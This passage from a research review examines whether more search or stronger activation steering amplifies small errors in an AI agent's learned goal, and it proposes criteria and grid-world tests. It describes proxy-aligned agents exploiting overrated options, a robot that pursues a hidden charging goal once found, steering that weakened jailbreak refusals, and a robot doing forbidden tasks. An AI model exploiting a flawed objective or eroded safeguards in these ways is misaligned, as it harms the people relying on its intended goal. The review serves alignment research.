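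The experiments covered eleven language models and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. As steering strength increased, many tokens rose and then fell in probability, a few came to dominate, and prediction error grew before levelling off. The theory's prediction that the tokens with the most extreme contrast scores would dominate held only for steering at the final layer; at a middle layer, other tokens generally dominated. The presence of the target concept, as judged by another language model, mostly rose towards a plateau, although in some cases the output filled with punctuation marks and became incoherent.

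The link between steering strength and optimization is exact only in the simplified model. In a real network, increasing the strength makes tokens related to the vector more likely and weakens the connection between the prompt and the answer. Both effects can make the output worse.

### What happens as the strength increases

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early sweep of steering strengths, used directions found by dictionary learning rather than by contrasting texts. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 of these directions, called features, at strengths from −20 to 20. Most of the features related to social bias or politics. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range.

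Even within the safe range, steering a feature could affect topics other than its apparent one. Increasing the steering strength from −5 to 5 on a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. Steering a feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration more than steering a feature about immigration did.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B at steering strengths from 1 to 20. The behaviours ranged from writing in capital letters to deceiving users and imitating Marie Curie. Another language model scored each answer for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. The trait score usually peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout, nearly to zero at the highest strengths. A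 few behaviours, mostly formatting ones, benefited from stronger steering.

The simplified theory doesn't predict that a trait will fade, because under that theory the target concept only becomes more likely. The fall is therefore more likely to reflect broken text, in which the judge could no longer find the trait.

Another of their results seems to support the prediction about small errors, but differences in vector length could also explain it. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples both worked best and broke down at higher strengths, as one would expect if more examples made the vector more accurate. But the activation differences also shrank as they added examples, so the same strength probably changed the activations less. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to rescale the vectors to equal length.

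Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered thirteen models as they summarized articles and conversations. Above a strength of about 2, the models began to invent facts that suited the steered property, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. Steering for sentiment caused more invented facts than steering for readability, and larger models degraded less.

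The invented good news in the summaries is the closest these sweeps come to over-optimization of an imperfect target. With Llama 8B, positive sentiment kept increasing with steering strength, but above a strength of 1.5 the summaries became less similar to those written by people. Adding good news that isn't in the article raises the sentiment score but makes the summary worse. In contrast, when steering towards a topic, the topic score itself fell at a strength of 5, when the text had degraded.

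### Whether the trait or the method does the damage

Some traits could lower accuracy by themselves, since a model that jokes about a chemistry question may answer it less carefully. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, therefore compared a feature-steering tool, Auto Steer, with asking for the same behaviour in the prompt. They used 14 behaviours, such as being funny or empathetic, and 171 MMLU questions. Behaviour scores run from 0 to 5, and the maximum coherence score is also 5.

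| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no instruction | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, no instruction | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
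| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the steering method, not the target behaviour, causes most of the loss. The comparison with prompting is weak evidence for this, because prompting hardly changed the larger model's behaviour. The smaller model provides better evidence, because with the combined method it showed more of the requested behaviour than with Auto Steer alone, yet answered more questions correctly.

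Steering only where it is needed does less damage. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave two models system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. Adding the same vector to every token lowered scores on three capability tests even at the best strength, and performance collapsed at higher strengths.

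Their two alternatives measure how far each token's activations already lie in the desired direction and change only those below a threshold. One moves these activations to a fixed target value, while the other reflects them across the threshold, so tokens further below it move further. Both restored honesty and compassion about as well as constant steering and mostly preserved the models' abilities. The main exception was honesty steering with a fixed target on Llama 70B, where many ordinary tokens also fell around or below the threshold. The difference between constant steering and these alternatives resembles Carlsmith's distinction between maximizing a value and using it as a filter, because the alternatives leave a token unchanged if it is already good enough.

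### Steering a network that learned the wrong goal

Most of these vectors represent a style or a trait. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) altered a representation more closely tied to a goal. It studied a small network that guides a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner, so this is proxy alignment, as with the agent trained on red doors.

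The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the location of the cheese. Each channel is a grid that corresponds to the maze. Setting one activation in one channel to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching place in the maze, even though the cheese was somewhere else. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the mouse's average probability of a correct step towards the chosen place was 0.647 with this change and 0.695 with a smaller change to all 11 channels, so the larger change to one channel didn't make up for leaving out the others. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either change, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

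Mini and colleagues also built a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the mouse moved made it much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect, and tuning the strength made no appreciable difference. If the vector represented the strength of the network's goal of reaching cheese, adding it should have made the mouse more likely to go for it. Mini and colleagues suggest that subtracting the vector mostly hides the cheese from the network. In that case, the vector changes something more like a belief than a goal, and adding it has no effect because the mouse already sees the cheese.

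A second vector pointed towards the top-right corner, and Turner, who supervised the project, tried it at several strengths. In one maze, a strength of 0.5 had a minor effect and a strength of 1 drew the mouse strongly to the corner. Strengths of 5 and 10 had little further effect. At 20 the policy broke down, and the mouse became much more likely to move down or left, away from the corner. The results at lower strengths make damage to the network a more likely explanation for this reversal than a new goal in the opposite corner.

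These results concern the strength of a signal inside this network. They provide little evidence about search effort, because nobody has shown that the network searches through plans. Stronger activations may not even mean stronger motivation. In a later network with several targets, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* found that strongly negative activations marked the regions of interest, and that these activations became much more positive as the agent collected its targets.

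### Separating damage from a distorted goal

Incoherent output at high steering strength could mean that the model is pursuing a distorted target to an extreme, or that it can no longer pursue any target. Adding random vectors of the same length is a useful control. If they also make the output incoherent at the same strength, the size of the added vector is enough to explain the incoherence. If the model stays coherent with random vectors but the steering vector causes errors related to its meaning, the vector's direction matters too.

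*Playing Devil's Advocate* compared each steering vector with ten random ones at the same strength. It flagged a result as degraded when the model agreed with users about half the time, as it would by guessing, and the model's underlying scores approached those for random vectors. It also chose each strength on one half of the questions and tested it mostly on the other half, which makes a lucky result less likely. Members of the maze team ran a simpler version of the random-vector control, using random numbers of about the same size as those in the cheese vector. These made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, whereas subtracting the cheese vector left it moving competently towards the corner. Bas and Novak describe no such control for their sweep, so we can't tell from it how much of the decline was specific to the 50 behaviours.

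Random vectors are a fairly weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction that the network uses, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. It may therefore disturb the network less than a meaningful vector of the same length, even if neither is related to goals. Meaningful but unrelated directions are a stricter control, and Anthropic's sweep comes close to using them. Its 29 features differed in meaning, but accuracy began to fall sharply at about the same strength for all of them, which suggests that the loss depended mostly on steering strength.

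Competence checks show whether the model can still do ordinary tasks. Without them, a low number of misaligned answers could reflect either weak steering or broken text. Both occurred in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which steered Qwen3.5-27B towards harmful behaviour on 313 prompts. At a strength of 1, all 313 answers were coherent, but only one was harmful enough to count. Only 63 answers were coherent at a strength of 3 and only 4 at a strength of 5, which limited how many could count as both coherent and harmful.

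Comparing methods at equal competence is one way to build in such a check. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) searches for the strength at which each method reaches a chosen level of coherence, then estimates how much of the trait the model shows at that level. Comparing vectors of different accuracy at the same coherence would also be a fairer test of whether small errors matter.

A model can pass general competence checks and still fail in a way specific to what researchers changed. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. They measured whether the models kept their general abilities, still refused harmful requests, and still refused them when the request included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around safety training.

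One of the five methods Goyal and Daumé tested removes the part of the steering direction that overlaps with refusal of harmful requests. On Llama 8B, it changed scores on two ability tests by no more than 2 points and lowered the safety score on plain harmful requests only from 97% to 94%. With jailbreaks, the safety score fell from 55% to 30%. Every method lowered safety under jailbreaks on every model, by 5 to 30 points. Goyal and Daumé list twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks, none of which tested whether related behaviour survives a change of conditions like the addition of a jailbreak.

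The model kept its other abilities, so this result looks more like a slightly wrong target than general damage. Steering meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests seems to have also weakened refusals that should have stayed. But the experiment compared only steered and unsteered models, so it doesn't show that the error grows with strength. Random vectors might also weaken the same safeguards. Researchers could settle both points by measuring jailbreak safety and other abilities at each steering strength, and comparing the results with those from random vectors of equal length.

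## What would count as the signature, and how to rule out other causes

An agent may do worse with more search because its goal is slightly wrong, its world model is wrong, its search method is flawed, or strong steering has broken its network. Most of the experiments above leave at least two of these explanations open. A direct test of the prediction would have to distinguish between them.

### Varying search and error separately

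The test varies the agent's search effort and the size of the error in its learned objective, while keeping the networks, world model and starting positions the same. For each combination, researchers record the agent's score for the chosen option, that option's true value and, where possible, the best true value among the options considered. They use these values to calculate the overestimation gap and the shortfall.

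If search makes errors in the goal matter more, extra search should help less, or do more harm, as the error gets larger. Testing this requires varying both search effort and the size of the error. If only search effort changes, a fall in true value could come from the search method. Changing only the error doesn't settle the question either, because a larger error will probably make the agent do worse whether or not search makes it matter more. *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2021) varied only the error. It added random noise of different sizes to the value estimates of an agent in a grid world, but always allowed a search of 500 positions.

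Karwowski and colleagues came closest to this design. They used ten blended rewards, each at 27 levels of optimization pressure, but their agents did not compare plans.

Nguyen and Ramanujan divided the share of correct decisions at each planning budget by the share with ten simulations, which is a convenient way to report the results. A ratio below 1 means the extra search made decisions worse.

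### Six criteria

A result that met all of these criteria would be strong evidence that search amplifies a small error in the goal:

1. The own score of the chosen option keeps rising as search increases.
2. The true value of that option lags behind the best one available, or falls.
3. The effect is larger when the error, measured beforehand, is larger.
4. Replacing the learned evaluation with the exact one removes the effect, while the world model stays the same.
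5. The effect appears from the same starting states at every level of search.
6. The direction of the effect repeats across runs.

If the agent's score under its own goal stops rising, the search is no longer finding options that the goal favours more, so a wrong goal is a poor explanation for any further loss. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) compared expected with obtained reward for a similar purpose, and found that planners with a learned world model often expected more reward than they got, while planners with the true model did not. The first criterion, a rising own score, is informative for tree search but means little for best-of-N, where the top score cannot fall as more samples are added.

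The second criterion is necessary because the overestimation gap can widen even when the agent makes no bad choices. A fall in true value is stronger evidence than true value rising more slowly than the estimate.

Researchers should measure the error before the search, because they can call any bad choice an error in the goal once they know the results. The angle between the learned and true rewards, which Karwowski and colleagues used, works well in small environments. It is zero only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it ignores harmless differences of scale. Hubinger and colleagues mention a simpler check by Ibarz and colleagues, who plotted learned reward against true reward for the same behaviour. Both methods can miss a rare overrated option, so researchers should also record the largest error among the options that the biggest search could reach.

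The fourth criterion tests the cause directly. The evaluation includes the value function, which researchers would have to recompute from the exact reward. In theory, reward errors and world-model errors contribute separately. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove that for smooth, deterministic environments

error in predicted return ≤ e/(1 − γ) + C × d

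Here e is the largest reward error and d is the largest error in predicting one step. C depends on γ and on how sharply the reward, the policy and the environment respond to small changes. The bound held in all 525 test cases, but it was typically about 65 times the actual error, so we can learn little from it about which error matters more in practice.

Errors in the reward model and the world model can also interact in a real agent. *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (2022) points out that a planner applies its reward model to situations the world model predicts. If those predictions are wrong, the reward model has to score situations unlike any in its training data, and the scores can be arbitrarily wrong. Replacing the learned world model with an exact one could then remove errors that seemed to come from the reward model. Researchers should therefore test all four combinations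 of a learned or exact reward with a learned or exact world model.

Using the same starting states keeps differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison. Researchers can also check that the effect does not depend on a quirk of the layout. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) rotated and mirrored grid worlds and swapped the start with the goal, none of which changes the difficulty. Their agent did about equally well in each version.

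The sixth criterion is that the agent makes the same kind of mistake each time it searches, as it should if its goal is wrong, whereas noise leads to different mistakes. Repeating the search with one frozen agent is enough to check this. Separately trained agents may have learned different errors, so their mistakes could differ even if they all do worse with more search.

### A worked example

Suppose the warehouse floor is a six-by-six grid. The robot starts in the top-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner in ten moves, five to the right and five down, which allows 252 routes. Six boxes of glasses stand on the diagonal from the bottom-left corner to the top-right corner. Every route passes exactly one box, and the robot delivers that box.

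| Position on the diagonal | Sound glasses in the box | Routes that pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-left corner | 10 | 1 |
| Second | 6 | 25 |
| Third | 2 | 100 |
| Fourth | 4 | 100 |
| Fifth | 8 | 25 |
| Top-right corner | 0 (12 cracked) | 1 |

The intended objective gives one point for each sound glass and nothing for cracked ones. The learned reward is correct except that it gives some credit for each cracked glass. Even if it gives cracked glasses full credit, its average error over all routes is less than 0.05 points. The robot draws routes at random and takes the one with the highest learned reward. The table shows the average true value of the chosen route for four sizes of error, and its learned reward for the largest error.

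| Routes compared | No credit | Credit of 0.25 | Credit of 0.75 | Full credit | Own score with full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 12.0 |

With full credit, the robot meets all six criteria. As it searches harder, its own score keeps rising while the true value falls almost to zero, and this fall disappears when the robot uses the exact reward. The search also goes wrong in a consistent direction, ending at the cracked glasses 98% of the time when it covers 1,000 routes.

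The smaller errors show why the third criterion needs care. With a credit of 0.25, the cracked box scores 3 points, and the robot nearly always finds something better. With a credit of 0.75, the box scores 9, and going from 10 to 100 routes doesn't improve the result. But by 1,000 routes the robot has usually found the box with ten sound glasses, and it recovers. An experiment that compared only 10 routes with 1,000 would miss the effect of this error. Researchers therefore need to test several levels of search, and they should expect the harm to appear at thresholds instead of increasing smoothly with the size of the error.

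### Other causes of a similar curve

Now suppose that the robot gives no credit for cracked glasses, but its world model predicts that the top-right box contains 12 sound ones. It makes the same choices as the robot that gives full credit, and its own scores and the true values are also the same, so we can't tell from these figures which robot has the wrong goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a general version of this. Whenever a wrong world model makes an agent rank two policies in the wrong order, some wrong reward would make it rank them the same way with the right world model.

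If the reward depends only on which actions the agent takes, the score of a fixed sequence of actions does not depend on the world model, so a wrong ranking of such sequences must come from the reward. Researchers could use tasks of this kind to rule out the world model as a cause from the start.

They could also keep the agent's horizon short. The same paper gives a limit on how far ahead an agent can look before one policy can be clearly better than another under the true model but clearly worse under the learned one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learned model's probabilities are off by at most 1 percentage point. The two models can then rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than 1 unit of reward, only if 1/(1 − γ), a measure of how far ahead the agent looks, exceeds 11. With an error of at most 0.1 percentage points, the limit is about 33.

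A flaw in the search shows up when the reward and the world model are both exact. Averaging can cause such a flaw, as in lookahead pathology. Suppose the robot samples routes that start with each move and picks the move whose routes have the higher average score. The box with ten sound glasses requires moving down first, but routes that start down average 3.6 points and routes that start to the right average 4.0. With one route per move and ties broken at random, the robot moves down 43% of the time. With a hundred routes per move, it moves down about 4% of the time. Its own score for the chosen move falls from 4.8 to about 4, so this robot fails the first criterion as well as the fourth.

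Unfamiliar situations can make an agent do badly at every level of search. A robot that has never seen the boxes in a new warehouse may misjudge most of them and choose poorly even when it compares only ten routes. Starting the test in familiar warehouses rules out this explanation. A large search can still lead from a familiar start to unfamiliar options, but researchers should not try to exclude that, because it is one of the ways search is thought to make errors worse.

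A loss of competence can also meet the first two criteria. If long planning drains the robot's battery and makes it drop glasses, its own score rises while the true value falls. But the robot would also drop glasses if it had an exact reward, or if researchers chose its route after it had spent the same time planning, so these two controls can show that lost competence is the cause. For interventions inside a network, random-direction controls test for the same problem.

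The next table compares these causes in the grid world, along with the two other kinds of wrong goal from the 2019 paper.

| What is wrong | With more routes | With the exact reward | With the exact world model | A further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong reward | Own score rises, true value eventually falls | Fall disappears | No change | Reduce the credit for cracked glasses |
| Wrong world model | The same | No change | Fall disappears | Shorten the horizon |
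| Flawed search | Own score and true value both fall | No change | No change | Take the best route instead of the best average |
| Unfamiliar warehouse | True value is low from the start | Depends on what the robot misjudges | Depends on what the robot misjudges | Start in familiar warehouses |
| Loss of competence | Own score rises, true value falls | No change | No change | Choose the route for the robot |
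| Proxy alignment | Own score rises, true value eventually falls | Fall disappears | No change | Separate the proxy from the intended goal |
| Suboptimality alignment | The same, often suddenly | Fall disappears | No change, or worse behaviour | Remove what makes good behaviour pay |

### Telling approximate alignment from a worse goal

Proxy-aligned and suboptimality-aligned agents also have a wrong learned objective, so they can meet all six criteria. Passing the test would show that search made an error in the goal more harmful, but not that the goal was approximately right.

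A robot that values a box's weight is a simple case of proxy alignment. Cracked glasses weigh as much as intact ones, so this robot prefers the top-right box, just like a robot that cannot see cracks. Researchers could tell the two apart by adding a heavy box of bricks, which only the robot that values weight would want. Using a larger network could also provide a weak clue, because it should reduce approximation error but would not be expected to remove a proxy that fits the training data perfectly.

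Suboptimality alignment is harder to rule out because it predicts the same change with more search. Suppose the robot only wants to charge its battery. The depot gives it one unit of charge for each sound glass it delivers, so the robot usually does its job well. But the top-right corner has an unguarded charger with 12 units. The robot behaves well until its search finds the charger. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example with a simple strategy and a complicated one.

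This robot, which wants charge, scores all 252 routes exactly as the robot that gives full credit for cracked glasses does. Its behaviour changes just as suddenly, since a rare large error has the same effect as a newly discovered strategy. Showing the bad route to a robot that searches very little does not tell them apart either, because both would take it. Researchers would have to guess how the goal is connected to the good behaviour, then change that connection. For example, if the depot stops charging the battery, the robot that wants charge no longer has a reason to deliver sound glasses, while the one that misjudges cracks keeps delivering them.

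A clearer sign is that correcting the world model makes the behaviour worse. This happens when the good behaviour depends on a false belief, as with the cleaning robot that thinks dirt ceases to exist. An agent whose goal is nearly right should usually do at least as well with better predictions, though they may also help it find the options it overrates.

### How the main experiments measure up

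In the table below, a dash means the experiment does not clearly meet the criterion. "By definition" means the criterion must hold because selecting by the exact score cannot lower that score. The table leaves out the steering experiments, which do not vary search, and the board games in which more search improved play.

| Experiment | Own score rises | True value lags or falls | Grows with error measured beforehand | Exact evaluation removes it | Same starting states | Repeats |
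|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karwowski and colleagues, blended rewards | yes | falls in 19.3% of cases | weakly | by definition | yes | yes |
| Gao and colleagues, best-of-N | yes | yes | partly | by definition | – | partly |
| Stahlberg and Byrne, exact search for translations | yes | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| Singh, frozen critics | yes | yes | – | partly | – | yes |
| Liu and colleagues, gradient search | yes | slightly | – | – | yes | – |
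| Khattar and colleagues, simulated robots | yes | in some task groups | partly | – | yes | partly |
| Hamrick and colleagues, MuZero | – | mostly in new mazes | – | – | partly | yes |
| Chang and colleagues, search on or off | partly | yes | – | – | – | yes |
| Gema and colleagues, longer reasoning | – | on some tasks | – | – | yes | partly |

Only the first row comes close to meeting every criterion, but that study involved no search through plans and many large errors.

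The planning experiments are weakest on the fourth criterion. Hamrick and colleagues swapped in an exact world model but not an exact value function, so they could only infer the source of the remaining harm. Khattar and colleagues had an exact scorer for comparison, but the errors in their faulty scorers were errors in a world model.

Hex would suit a better experiment because perfect play is known on small boards. Researchers could start with an exact evaluation, add errors of known sizes and shapes, and vary how much planning an agent that knows the rules can do. The errors should include rare large ones as well as random noise. Because the errors would be planted, the experiment wouldn't show whether training produces harmful ones.

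### What a flat curve means

An agent's goal may still be wrong if more search does not lower true value, or stops changing it. In the grid world, a robot with the exact reward and one that gives 0.25 credit for cracked glasses have the same true values to one decimal place. The second robot's error is too small to change which box wins.

Limiting the search can hide a much larger error. Suppose a policy prior never proposes the two routes through the corners, because the robot rarely took them in training. If the learned goal gives full credit for cracked glasses, the true value then rises from 7.1 when the robot searches ten routes to 8.0 when it searches a hundred, and stays there. The limit prevents the disaster, but it also keeps the robot from getting the box with ten sound glasses.

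Real search methods differ in this way too. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) increased the errors of a value function and measured how often several methods still solved puzzles. One best-first method solved nearly all of them with accurate values, but its success rate fell to as low as 0% with large errors. Another method, AdaSubS, did almost equally well at every error level. It searches through subgoals proposed by a separate network and uses the value function only to choose between them, so we can't infer much from its steady success rate about whether its value estimates are accurate.

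To tell these cases apart, researchers can compare learned and exact scores on a broad sample of options, including some that the agent would never choose. If the scores agree everywhere the search can reach, the curve is flat because there is no error to find. If they disagree, researchers can loosen the restraint. If the curve falls only after that, the restraint was preventing harm, although loosening it may also expose errors in the world model. He and colleagues did something similar when they removed the policy prior from MuZero's search.

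A third step is to plant an overrated option and check that the experiment detects it. Without this step, a flat curve may only mean that the experiment was too small. With ten routes, the robot that gives full credit finds the cracked glasses in 3.9% of searches, so someone who ran twenty searches would have a 45% chance of never seeing the problem.

### Why the test is hardest for language models

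Researchers can vary how long a language model reasons, but they cannot yet read out its learned objective or replace it with an exact one. They therefore cannot properly test the third and fourth criteria. The first is also uncertain, because a model's rating of its own answer may differ from whatever made it choose that answer.

Researchers can read and replace simpler things in a model, such as which step of a task it will carry out next. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model with 32 billion parameters programming tasks that listed two to four steps. They could usually tell which step the model would carry out next, several tokens before it began, from the outputs of 122 attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. When they copied these outputs from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually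 carried out the same step in C++.

But the prompt had stated these goals, and the evidence suggests that the model keeps rereading them there. The method therefore recovers what the model is about to do with its instructions, not a standard for judging plans that it learned in training. Replacing even a stated goal may require changes in many places, because the model could still do most tasks when the researchers stopped the 122 heads from reading the task. It did much worse only when they blocked 250 heads.

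A goal read from a model's activations can mislead. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) reports that a simulated robot told not to do certain tasks did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 attempts. The goal reading was similar whether the instruction asked for a task or prohibited it. Being able to read the goal also did not guarantee being able to change it. Adding a fixed vector at an early layer redirected the robot in 12 of 18 attempts. At later layers, fixed vectors and one-off changes to the prompt's activations failed in all 158 attempts, although changing the activations for every action token could redirect the robot.

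Behaviour alone is a poor substitute. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent may fail because it lacks ability rather than the goal. In one of their experiments, a language model navigated a grid containing a useless key. It picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The model may have learned to value keys, or it may have wrongly believed that it needed this one. Varying the reasoning budget would show whether the attraction grows, but not which explanation is right.

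A more practical experiment would give a language model an explicit scoring rule with a known flaw, then vary the flaw and the reasoning budget. Researchers could calculate the score and the true value of every answer, and could swap in the correct rule without changing the model. A capable model might notice the flaw and choose not to exploit it, so they would have to check whether it was still trying to maximize the score. Even then, the experiment would test how the model pursues an assigned goal, which may differ from how it pursues a goal it learned in training.
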